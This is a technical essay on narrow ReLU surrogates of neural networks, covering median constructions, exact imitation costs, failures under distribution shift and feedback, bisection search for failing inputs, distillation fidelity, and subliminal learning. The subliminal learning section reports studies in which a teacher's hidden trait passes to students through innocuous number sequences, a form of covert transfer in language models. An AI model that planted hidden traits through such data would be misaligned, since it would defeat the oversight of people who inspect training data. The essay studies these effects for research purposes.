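In *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, Lu, Shen, Yang and Zhang start with a network that approximates a smooth function except on thin strips at the edges of grid cells. Along one coordinate, they evaluate the network at the input and at a nearby point on each side, then take the median of the three values. At most one of the points lies in a strip, so at least two of the values are nearly right, and the median is too. Repeating this for every coordinate takes $3^d$ evaluations for a $d$-dimensional input, or 59,049 when $d = 10$.

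*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) needs only $2d+1$ evaluations, or 21 for ten input coordinates. It places the evaluation points along a diagonal, so all coordinates move together, and takes one median instead of nested ones.

Both papers approximate smooth functions, but the method also works for Vardi and colleagues' surrogate. Neither paper states the following result, which has a short proof.

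Scale each coordinate to a value $u$ between 0 and 1, with a small margin at the top. The encoder keeps $c_0$ digits, so its grid cells have length $2^{-c_0}$. Make $2d+1$ copies of the surrogate, numbered $j=0,\dots,2d$. Before reading any digits, copy $j$ adds the shift

$$t_j=\frac{j}{2d+1}\,2^{-c_0}$$

to every coordinate. All copies use the spacing $s=2^{-c_0}/(4d+2)$ between their test points.

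Each cell then contains one failing interval, of length $2s=2^{-c_0}/(2d+1)$. The shifts are also $2s$ apart and divide the cell evenly, so at most one of the values $u+t_0,\dots,u+t_{2d}$ lies in a failing interval. Each of the $d$ coordinates therefore spoils at most one of the $2d+1$ copies, which leaves at least $d+1$ good copies.

The outputs of the good copies are within $\varepsilon$ of the target's output, because a shift of less than one cell leaves the encoded value within one cell of $u$, as the earlier error analysis requires. At most $d$ of the $2d+1$ outputs can lie outside this range, so the median lies inside it, however large the spoiled outputs are. With only $d+1$ copies, at least one would still be right on every input, but the median could be wrong.

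For example, with $d=1$, three digits and a target that returns its input, the shifts are 0, $\frac1{24}$ and $\frac2{24}$, and $s=\frac1{48}$. The table gives the value each copy encodes.

| Input | Shift 0 | Shift 1/24 | Shift 2/24 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46875 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.43 | 0.375 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.385 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.015 | 0.375 |

A different copy fails in each row, but the median is always within one cell (0.125) of the input. Each copy's failing intervals cover a third of the range. For $d=10$, each copy's failing region covers 39% of the cube.

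The copies can be this unreliable because $s$ no longer has to shrink with $\delta$ or with the density ratio. Neither $\beta$ nor $\delta$ appears in the guarantee, the weights or the size of the network. The result covers data on a surface, data on a grid and adversarially chosen inputs, as long as they lie in the cube.

### What the median costs

Running the copies one after another multiplies the depth by about $2d+1$. Each copy uses $5d$ neurons while it encodes its input. Another $d$ neurons store the input for later copies, and up to $2d$ store the outputs of finished copies. One neuron is enough for each output if the network clips the output and adds a constant to make it non-negative. The width is then at most $\max\{8d,3d+10\}$.

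A better arrangement runs only the encoders one after another. They are short, with depth proportional to $c_0$. The network then processes the $2d+1$ packed numbers in parallel, using ten neurons for each, for a width of $20d+10$. The depth is of the same order as for a single surrogate, and the number of nonzero weights grows by a factor of about $2d+1$.

Computing the median takes only a small network. For non-negative numbers $a$ and $b$, the larger is $b+\sigma(a-b)$ and the smaller is $a-\sigma(a-b)$. Comparing neighbours in alternating pairs sorts $2d+1$ numbers in $2d+1$ rounds, and each round takes one layer of $3d+1$ neurons. For three numbers, *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* gives an exact three-layer network, which subtracts the maximum and the minimum from the sum. Nagler uses a sorting network whose depth grows only as $(\log d)^2$.

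*The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) gives a shallower sorting network, with two hidden layers, but the network works only on numbers that are clearly separated. It is unsuitable here because the outputs of the good copies nearly coincide.

The median also avoids the earlier obstacle to packing all inputs into one number, because it uses $2d+1$ packed numbers. Some targets require at least $d$, such as the one that returns its $d$ inputs unchanged. If a surrogate packs these inputs continuously into fewer than $d$ numbers, then by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem some two opposite points have the same packed numbers, and the earlier argument applies.

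### A universal network and digits with gaps

A theorem by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (2025), leads to a similar conclusion in a different way. A single fixed ReLU network receives the input $x$, the desired accuracy $\varepsilon$, and a number that encodes a description of a function. It then runs repeatedly on its own output, and after enough repetitions the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the function's value at every $x$ in $[0,1]^d$.

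The number of repetitions is polynomial in the time needed to compute the function to that accuracy. Evaluating a ReLU network with short rational weights takes little time, so for fixed $d$ the theorem implies that a narrow network of polynomial depth can imitate it uniformly, but the theorem does not give an explicit exponent. The theorem states a width of at most 12, which can hold only for small $d$ because uniform approximation needs width at least $d+1$.

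Writing numbers differently would not be enough to remove the exceptional inputs. Nagler describes a base-3 system that uses only the digits 0 and 1. There is a gap between the numbers that start with 0 and those that start with 1, so a network can compute the first digit without error using a ramp inside the gap. This works for numbers that a network stores internally, but an input can fall inside a gap. No continuous map turns the whole interval $[0,1]$ into a set of numbers with such gaps, as Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out for a similar base-4 system in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*.

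### Exact imitation, one neuron at a time

A target with one hidden layer computes $b+\sum_j c_j\sigma(A_j(x))$, where each $A_j$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. Hanin (2017), in *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width*, rewrites such a network with width $d+2$ and $n+2$ hidden layers, without changing its output anywhere on $[0,1]^d$. In each layer, $d$ neurons carry the input $x$, one neuron $y$ computes the current neuron of the target, and one neuron $z$ holds the running total. Before the ReLU, the step from one layer to the next is

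$$(x,y,z)\mapsto\big(x,\;A_j(x),\;z+c_{j-1}y\big).$$

The ReLU does not change $x$, because the inputs are non-negative. The running total starts at a constant large enough to keep it positive, and the last layer subtracts that constant.

Outside the cube, inputs can be negative and no constant is large enough for every input. Vardi and colleagues therefore use two neurons per input coordinate, for $\sigma(x_i)$ and $\sigma(-x_i)$, and state a width of $2d+2$ for exact agreement on all of $d$-dimensional space. The weights in their proof do not achieve this, because the construction adds a neuron's weighted sum to the running total before applying the ReLU instead of after. For the target $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)=|x|$, their network outputs 0 at $x=1$ instead of 1.

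The stated width is still correct. One neuron can compute the current term, and another can store the running total plus a constant and a large multiple of $\sum_i|x_i|$. This sum grows fast enough to keep the stored value non-negative, and the network can compute it from the neurons that carry the input.

Exact agreement on the whole line can take more width than on part of it. Holstermann (2023), in *On the Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, gives a zigzag function that no network of width 2 can compute on the whole line. The function is

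$$\max\{3x-2,\;\min\{2-3x,\;3x\}\}.$$

For $x\ge0$, width 2 is enough, by a general lemma on nested maxima and minima in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*.

### Deeper targets

Vardi and colleagues extend exact imitation to targets with $L$ layers. Each neuron in a later layer is the output of a smaller network that ends at that neuron. Suppose there is already a narrow version of each of these smaller networks. The new network runs the narrow versions one after another and adds up their weighted outputs. Repeating this for each layer gives exact agreement on every input, with width $2(d+L-1)$ and depth

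$$(2n)^{L-1}+2.$$

For $n=100$, $d=10$ and $L=8$, the exact surrogate has width 34 and depth about $1.3\times10^{16}$. The approximate surrogate's depth is $n^2L^2=640{,}000$ times a logarithm and a constant, or about 55 million layers when weights and inputs are at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The formula for the exact surrogate's depth rounds up generously, but adding up the steps in the proof still gives about $10^{14}$ layers, about two million times as many as in the approximate surrogate.

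The exact network is so deep because it has no room to store all the outputs of a layer and must recompute each earlier neuron whenever a later one uses it. In this example, it computes each first-layer neuron $n^{L-2}$ times, or a trillion times. The approximate surrogate avoids this repetition by packing $n$ rounded outputs into one number. The exact network can't do the same, because its outputs can be arbitrary real numbers and no continuous function packs two of them into one without losing information.

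With few layers, there is little to repeat. The next table shows how the two depths change with $L$ for $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10$, with the same $\varepsilon$ and limits on weights and inputs. The approximate depths are for the side-by-side median version, which is within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere on the cube.

| Layers of the target | Exact | Within 0.01 on the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 4.5 million |
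| 3 | 1 million | 0.53 billion |
| 4 | 1 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 2.4 billion |

For two or three layers, exact imitation needs far fewer parameters than the high-probability surrogates. With three layers, the exact network has about 600 million parameters, the original high-probability surrogate has about 57 billion, and the median version has more. Vardi and colleagues point out that, for a constant number of inputs and $L=2$ or $L=3$, exact imitation increases the number of parameters by at most a constant factor.

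### Counting the pieces instead

Another approach uses only the function the target computes, not its layers. A ReLU network computes a piecewise affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant on each of finitely many pieces. If the function is also convex, it is the maximum of affine functions $g_1,\dots,g_N$, one for each piece.

Hanin computes such a maximum exactly on $[0,1]^d$ with width $d+1$ and depth $N$, provided the function is non-negative. The network carries the input and a running maximum $y$. To include the next function $g$, it computes $\sigma(y-g(x))$ and adds $g(x)$, which gives $\max\{y,g(x)\}$.

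This is very efficient for a function with few pieces. The maximum of $d$ non-negative numbers has $d$ pieces, so a network of width $d+1$ and depth $d$ computes it exactly. It does so even when two numbers tie for the maximum, where Safran and colleagues' shallower network fails.

Every function that a ReLU network computes is the difference of two convex functions, each a maximum of affine functions. Hanin uses this to reproduce any target network with non-negative output exactly on the cube, with a network of width $d+3$ whose depth is twice the total number of affine functions in the two maxima. One hidden layer of 100 neurons can divide a ten-dimensional cube into about $1.9\times10^{13}$ regions. If all its output weights are positive, the function is convex and can have a different affine piece on each region, so its maximum can need that many affine functions. Computing the neurons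 one at a time instead takes 102 hidden layers.

Holstermann also starts from the number of pieces. For a target with $H$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons whose output is zero outside a bounded region, exact imitation takes width $2d+6$ and

$$O\big(n^{Hd(d+1)^2}\big)$$

hidden layers. This width does not depend on the target's depth, unlike in Vardi and colleagues' construction. The depth is polynomial in $n$ if $d$ and $H$ are fixed, but the exponent grows quickly. For $n=100$, $d=10$ and $H=7$, the expression in brackets is $10^{16{,}940}$. The result is much better with a single input, where width 3 and $k-2$ hidden layers are enough for any piecewise affine function with $k\ge3$ pieces.

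### Whether exact imitation must cost more

Vardi and colleagues conjecture that, for general $L$ and $d$, a narrow network must have more parameters than the network it imitates exactly. They leave proving this, or finding a more efficient construction, as an open problem, and no later paper appears to have settled it.

A counting argument by Lu, Pu and colleagues gives a weaker lower bound. They evaluate wide networks with one input and depth 3 at $2k^4$ points. The resulting lists of outputs fill a region of dimension $2k^4$. Narrower networks with fewer than $2k^4$ parameters cannot fill such a region, so some wide networks have no exact equivalent among them. A narrow network that exactly imitates a wide one therefore cannot, in general, have many fewer parameters, but the argument does not show that it needs more.

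The median construction moves from agreement on most inputs to agreement within $\varepsilon$ on every input in the cube without increasing the order of the depth. If exact imitation needs exponential depth, the reason must be requiring zero error or agreement outside the cube. The conjecture predicts only some increase in parameters, so a proof might not rule out an exact network of polynomial size.

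### Smooth activations at the same depth

For networks with smooth activations, the derivative matching of Wang and colleagues gives uniform imitation at the target's own depth. One layer contributes

$$y(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\sigma\big(w_i\cdot f(x)\big)$$

to the next layer's weighted sums. In this formula, $\sigma$ is the smooth activation, $f(x)$ is the output of the previous layer, and $w_i$ and $v_i$ are neuron $i$'s incoming and outgoing weights.

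For each neuron, the method lists the value and all derivatives with respect to $x$, up to order $k$, at one point. Each list has $D_k=\binom{d+k}{d}$ entries, so at most $D_k$ of the lists are linearly independent. The method keeps the neurons for a largest linearly independent set of lists. Every other list is a weighted sum of those in the set, so the method deletes its neuron and adjusts the outgoing weights of the kept neurons to preserve the layer's value and derivatives up to order $k$ at that point.

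Suppose a layer has one input and three sigmoid neurons, with incoming weights 1, 2 and 3 and outgoing weights of 1. At zero, the neurons' values are all $\frac12$, and their slopes are $\frac14$, $\frac24$ and $\frac34$. The middle neuron's value and slope are the averages of the other two, so we can delete it and raise the remaining outgoing weights to 1.5. The new layer's output is off by 0.002 at $x=0.25$, 0.011 at $x=0.5$ and 0.039 at $x=1$.

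To control the error away from the expansion point, the theorem needs functions that extend smoothly to complex inputs. The layer must have such an extension within some radius $\rho$ of the expansion point, and the inputs must stay within a smaller radius $R$. For any $\rho_0$ between $R$ and $\rho$, the error is then at most a constant times

$$\Big(\frac{R}{\rho_0}\Big)^{k+1}.$$

The constant depends on the target's weights and on how large the neurons' values get on complex inputs. The sigmoid is infinite at $\pm i\pi$, which limits $\rho$. The GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU, has no such points.

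Since each additional order of derivatives multiplies the bound by $R/\rho_0$, the necessary order $k$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The width is therefore

$$O\big((\log(1/\varepsilon))^d\big).$$

This width grows slowly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks but quickly with the number of inputs $d$. With $R/\rho_0=\frac12$, the theorem's constant $C_0=1$, and $\varepsilon=0.01$ for one layer, the formula gives a width of 120 for two inputs and about 16 billion for ten.

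For a deep target, Wang and colleagues compress the last hidden layer first and work backwards. Compressing a layer can increase its outgoing weights by a factor of up to $D_k$, but in this order the larger weights do not affect the bounds for the layers not yet compressed. The constants in the width bound can grow with the size of the target's weights, so the theorem does not give one width that works for all targets regardless of their width.

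The method does not work for ReLUs because a corner at one point does not affect the derivatives at another. At $x=1$, the functions $\sigma(x)=\max\{0,x\}$ and $x$ have the same value and the same derivatives of every order, but they differ by 5 at $x=-5$.

In an experiment with random weights, Wang and colleagues compressed four hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 66 each. For GELU networks with two inputs in the unit disk, the largest error they found was below $10^{-7}$. They also trained five sigmoid networks, with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each, to fit a smooth function of two variables. After compression, a median width of 28 was enough to keep the mean squared error within 5% of the original network's. Compression reduced the number of parameters by a factor of about 304, without further training.

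None of the trained networks satisfied the theorem's condition on the radius, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. In the second layer, $R$ was at least three times $\rho$. The researchers tested 150,000 points and searched around the worst ones, but sampling cannot replace a guarantee because it can miss the largest error.

If the inputs lie exactly on a smooth surface described by $m$ coordinates, $m$ can replace $d$ in the width bound, provided the other conditions hold in the new coordinates. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 10 to 50 for the intrinsic dimension of common image collections. Matching derivatives up to the fifth order would then give a width of between 3,003 and about 3.5 million neurons per layer. The researchers leave open the case where inputs lie only near such a surface.

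## Using a surrogate on other inputs

An $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ match is a guarantee about one fresh input drawn from one distribution. In use, the data may change, the surrogate may run millions of times, its outputs may be fed back as inputs, and someone may search for inputs on which it fails. The match still limits the failure rate in only some of these cases.

### A changed distribution

If the density of the new inputs is at most $r$ times the old density everywhere, then every region is at most $r$ times as likely as before, so the surrogate fails with probability at most $r\delta$. For example, suppose a surrogate fails to match its target on one in a million scans from many hospitals ($\delta = 10^{-6}$), and one hospital supplies 0.1% of those scans. On that hospital's scans alone, $r$ is at most 1,000, so the failure rate is at most 0.1%. It reaches 0.1% if all the failures come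 from that hospital.

If we know only the total variation distance $t$ between the two distributions, the failure probability is at most $\delta+t$. Here $t$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions give to the same region. With $\delta=10^{-6}$ and $t=0.05$, the bound is 5.0001%, and a better surrogate hardly lowers it because only $\delta$ shrinks.

In high dimensions, a slight change to the inputs can make $t$ large. The earlier example had 784 independent Gaussian pixels with standard deviation 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 shifts the average brightness of a picture by 2.8 standard deviations, because that average has a standard deviation of only $0.1/28\approx0.0036$. The distance $t$ is then 0.84, so the bound allows the surrogate to fail on 84% of the new pictures.

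The true worst case is much milder. One in a million of the original pictures has an average brightness more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and after the change 2.5% of pictures exceed that level. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, no other exceptional set with the same original probability has a higher probability after the change.

| Added to each pixel | Total variation $t$ | Bound $\delta+t$ | Worst possible failure rate |
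|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 11% | 0.0004% |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 84% | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 99.5% | 80% |

The bound $r\delta$ gives no guarantee here, because the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities is unbounded. The guarantee for Vardi and colleagues' surrogate is better than any of these figures. Shifting a distribution does not change its highest density, so the density bound $\beta$ and the original $\delta$ both still hold as long as the pictures stay inside the cube.

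If the new distribution lies entirely on the exceptional set, a match on the original distribution doesn't guarantee a match on any input from the new one. In that case $r$ is at least $1/\delta$ and $t$ is at least $1-\delta$, so both bounds allow failure on every input.

A change in the data can also matter when the two outputs stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Suppose a system accepts an input if the output exceeds 0.5. A target output of 0.505 and a surrogate output of 0.498 differ by 0.007 but lead to opposite decisions. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026), which distils a detector of the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning, bounds the probability of different decisions by the probability that the outputs differ by more than $\varepsilon$ plus the probability that the target's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. If 0.1% of the original inputs and 10% of the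 new ones are that close to the threshold, the bound rises by 9.9 percentage points even if the surrogate matches the target's outputs as well as before.

### Many draws

The chance of at least one failure in $N$ independent draws is

$$1-(1-\delta)^N.$$

If $\delta$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over ten thousand independent draws and 63% over a million. To keep that chance at 1% over a million draws, $\delta$ must be about one in a hundred million.

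If the draws depend on each other, the chance of any failure and the expected number of failures are both still at most $N\delta$, but the failures can occur together. For example, suppose $\delta$ is one in a million and a camera sends the same randomly drawn picture a million times. The chance of any failure is at most one in a million, but if the surrogate fails on that picture, it fails all million times.

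Planning for many draws requires few extra bits in Vardi and colleagues' surrogate, because dividing $\delta$ by a million adds only about 20 bits to the encoder's weights.

### Outputs that become inputs

In many systems, a network's outputs affect its later inputs. A language model's next input includes each token it produces, and a controller's actions change its later sensor readings. After the first step, the inputs no longer come from the original distribution.

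In the simplest case, the surrogate equals the target exactly outside the exceptional set. Its run then matches the target's run until the target's run first enters that set. If the inputs at each of $T$ steps of the target's run have at most $r$ times the original density, the probability that the target's run enters the set is at most $Tr\delta$. The bound requires this density condition at every step, so it is not enough for the starting inputs alone to satisfy it.

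When the outputs differ by up to $\varepsilon$, the two runs also move further apart. If each step can double an existing difference and add a new error of 0.001, the difference after ten steps can reach 1.023. The surrogate then receives inputs that never occur in the target's run, and some may be exceptional.

An example of our own shows how poorly the guarantee can apply to a run. The target maps $x$ to $x/2$ on $[-1,1]$, and the starting inputs are uniform. The surrogate uses ten digits and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, so the spacing $s$ between the encoder's test points is about $2.4\times10^{-10}$. A digit changes at 0, the middle of the range, and the harmful interval next to it runs from $-4s$ to $-2s$.

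Suppose the surrogate now runs alongside the target, perhaps as a check on it, and both receive the target's last output as input. In a run that starts below zero, each step halves the input. The ends of the harmful interval differ by a factor of two, so almost every such run lands in it exactly once, within 30 steps. At the interval's midpoint, the encoder treats the input as −1, and the surrogate outputs −0.5 instead of almost 0. The error exceeds 0.1 over the middle four fifths of the interval. The surrogate therefore fails at some point in about half of all runs, although it fails on a single fresh input with probability below one in a million. The density of the inputs doubles at every step, so $r$ passes 500 million before the end.

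If the surrogate receives its own outputs instead, it avoids the interval between $-4s$ and $-2s$, because its outputs are multiples of $2^{-10}$ and none of these lies there. Its run stops at $-2^{-10}$, while the target's run continues towards zero. Feedback can therefore keep a run out of the exceptional set or lead it in, and $\delta$ does not determine which happens.

How far a student language model's text strays from its teacher's depends partly on the models' origins. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) studies students that learn from a teacher's evaluation of text the students wrote themselves. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's own base model, the student kept producing tokens to which the teacher assigned high probability. When the two came from different model families, the student often produced tokens to which the teacher assigned low probability.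 The teacher's evaluations are less reliable on such tokens, so the student gets worse guidance as its text moves away from what the teacher would write.

### Searched inputs

A person or program searching for particular inputs does not sample from the data distribution, but a limited search can only raise the probability of failure by a limited factor. Suppose an optimiser draws $N$ inputs from the data distribution and keeps the one with the highest surrogate output. The kept input has at most $N$ times the original density, so the surrogate fails on it with probability at most $N\delta$. With a hundred draws and $\delta$ at one in a million, this bound is one in ten thousand. If failures produce very large outputs, the optimiser keeps a failing input whenever it draws one, which happens 63% of the time with a million draws.

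An unrestricted search has no such limit, and in Vardi and colleagues' construction a very small change to any input can reach the exceptional set. The encoder divides each coordinate's range into cells of length $2A/2^{c_0}$, and a slab of the exceptional set runs along the lower side of every boundary between cells. From any input, increasing a single coordinate by at most one cell length reaches a slab. In the earlier example with 133 digits and $A=1$, a cell is about $2\times10^{-40}$ long. Every input in the cube is within that distance of the exceptional set, although the set's total probability is below $\delta$. Reducing $\delta$ makes the slabs thinner but does not move them.

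With two or more coordinates, these nearby failures can be severe. At every other boundary, only the last digit changes, and just below such a boundary the stray fraction described earlier spills into another coordinate's block. So every input has another input within about one cell of it where the surrogate uses a value of around $2^{240}$ for some coordinate.

With a single coordinate, there is no other block to corrupt, and the error is roughly proportional to the distance moved. If the range is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $h$ is a power of $\frac12$ longer than a cell, the next multiple of $h$ is at most $h$ away. Just below that multiple, the encoder's dip sets the changing digit and all later ones to zero, so the encoded value is too low by at least $h$. Causing an error of a tenth of the range may require moving the input by a tenth of the range, but a small move is enough to cause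 a tiny error.

Finding a failing input is also much easier than $\delta$ suggests. For the halving target, uniform sampling hits a harmful interval about once in four million draws. A searcher can instead start with two inputs one cell apart, on either side of zero, and test the midpoint. If the midpoint's output matches that of either input, the midpoint replaces that input and the searcher repeats the test. Any other output means that the midpoint is in the harmful interval. The interval always stays between the two inputs and is about one four-millionth the length of a cell, so about 22 tests are enough. The searcher needs neither the surrogate's weights nor the target.

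The search needs inputs with enough digits to fall inside such a narrow interval. It finds nothing if the builder placed the failing intervals between the permitted pixel or floating-point values, or used the median of several copies.

### Simplified models outside their data

A formula gives the exceptional set of a constructed surrogate. Trained networks usually have no such formula, only measurements on test data. Several experiments have compared an original network with a simplified copy on new kinds of inputs.

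In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to close brackets correctly. The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The researchers then simplified one attention layer, which selects the earlier symbols the model uses. They projected the layer's 32-dimensional internal vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most.

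With four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which remained almost perfect. A different simplification, which makes the layer use exactly one earlier symbol, closely matched the original on new patterns but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original's 75% or so. A surrogate can therefore match its target on some inputs outside the training data but not others, and its errors can make the target look better or worse than it is.

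The same researchers trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one attention head at a time lowered agreement with the original model more on the unseen languages than on Java. The effect was largest for a head that seems to help the model copy names from earlier in the code. On repeated names, the simplified model agreed with the original 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in an unseen language. Agreement did not fall noticeably on Java code with deeper nesting than in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other clues about brackets, so losing some precision matters less.

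One reason for such gaps is that the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that matter on other inputs. In a small network examined in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two directions were enough to recover an easy feature perfectly, but a harder feature stayed at chance level until at least four were kept. If the easy feature decides nearly all cases in the original data, testing a surrogate on those data will not show that it lacks the harder one.

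### Students that could match but do not

Distilled students often fail to match their teachers even on the original data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave student and teacher the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. A small student trained on handwritten digits, with several hundred thousand extra images, chose the teacher's answer on over 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, a larger student agreed with its teacher on below 80% of test images, even with added synthetic images in training.

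Longer training helped little. In a simpler set-up, student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images themselves after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement can also overstate how much a student has copied, because two good classifiers agree wherever both are right. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the first teacher almost as well as its own students did.

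The starting weights made a large difference only when they were near the teacher's final weights. Students that started 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights reached nearly 100% agreement, while those that started 25% of the way did not. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights made no difference, with 77.1% agreement on test images compared with 77.2% from random weights.

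Later work has found the same shortfall. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students that agreed more with their teacher gained more from small datasets, but agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how closely a student agreed with its teacher and how well the student performed. A student's good performance on a task is therefore poor evidence that it matches its teacher there, and even weaker evidence that it matches on other inputs.

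### What a shared start passes on

A student can also resemble its teacher on inputs that its training data don't cover. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) credits Alex Cloud and colleagues with first showing this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a student on the numbers alone, then ask the student for its favourite animal.

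*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion parameters. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of answers. A student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher chose it in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from the teacher that favored cats chose it in 91.1%.

They also studied a small network with two sets of outputs, one for classifying handwritten digits and one with no purpose, which they call ghost outputs. Both sets are computed from the same hidden layer. The teacher learned to classify digits, which changed its ghost outputs as a side effect. The student then learned to copy only the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise, without any digits, labels or class outputs.

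| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| same initial weights, training only the hidden layer | 73.11% |
| same initial weights, training only the ghost outputs' own weights | 8.37% |
| different initial weights | 9.52% |
| no training | 8.37% |

A short calculation explains why the start matters. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the teacher's final weights and the shared initial weights, and suppose it is small. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the copied outputs with respect to the weights, for one input. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the inner product of this change with $\Delta$ is

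$$\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0.$$

So the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input and whichever outputs the student copies. The same weights also affect the class outputs, so these tend to move toward the teacher's too. If the student starts from different initial weights, the difference between the outputs no longer has this form, and reducing it doesn't necessarily bring the weights closer together.

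This result is consistent with Stanton and colleagues' finding that the teacher's initial weights made no difference. Their students learned from the teacher's class outputs on photographs, and the researchers measured agreement on other, similar photographs. The data in that study supplied the information about classes, but the data in the ghost experiment supplied almost none, so the initial weights determined what the student did on digits.

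Papers disagree on whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, because teacher and student must turn the same bias into the same pattern of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without it, though usually much weaker. Using versions of Pythia, a small language model, they trained students on numbers from teachers biased towards a particular animal and measured how much the probability of naming that animal rose. In the table, a run is a success if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

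| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

In OLMo, a second family of models, the median rise was 9.6 points when the teacher and student started from the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise. The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token instead of from numbers it had written. Those lists include probabilities for animal names, so the training signal is more closely related to the trait. Tang and colleagues provide strong evidence that a shared start is not necessary, but a shared start still accounts for most of the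 effect in Pythia when students train on numbers alone.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. A student taught to prefer wolves named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% before training. A test in a single context can therefore miss a trait the student has picked up. The effect vanished when Nief, Fu and colleagues trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues found it under full training in a small Pythia model.

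In language models the signal can be very concentrated. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity. Removing that direction while the teacher generated its numbers left students trained on those numbers with almost none of the trait. Simon Schrodi and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), found that transfer depends on the rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect. Two teachers can therefore produce the same tokens at nearly every position in the training text, yet their students can give different answers to questions the text doesn't cover.

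## Checking a given surrogate

Vardi and colleagues derive their surrogate's guarantee from the way they construct it. Engineers usually get a surrogate by pruning, rounding or distillation, without such a proof. They can test it on random inputs, try to prove from the weights that it agrees with the original network, or use a compression method with its own guarantee.

### Fresh random inputs

The simplest check ignores the insides of both networks. A tester draws $n$ independent inputs from the data distribution, runs both networks on each and measures the gap between the outputs. Suppose no gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. If the surrogate's true failure rate were $\delta$ or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most $(1-\delta)^n$. The tester therefore chooses $n$ so that

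$$(1-\delta)^n\le\alpha,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-\delta)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\delta}.$$

A clean result then shows, with confidence $1-\alpha$, that the failure rate is below $\delta$. For $\delta=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this takes 2,995 inputs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Inputs, 95% confidence | Inputs, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
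| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 6,907,752 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra inputs, but each tenfold reduction in $\delta$ takes ten times as many. The size of the networks affects only how long each run takes. The data distribution doesn't need a density, so the test works equally well for pixels or for points on a surface. The test also covers the networks as they actually run, including rounding errors.

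Very small failure rates are impractical to confirm by sampling. The earlier example of a million uses needed a $\delta$ of about one in a hundred million, and confirming that takes about 300 million tests without a failure. Vardi and colleagues' construction can achieve a $\delta$ of $10^{-100}$ by adding about 332 bits to the encoder's weights, but nobody could confirm that rate by sampling.

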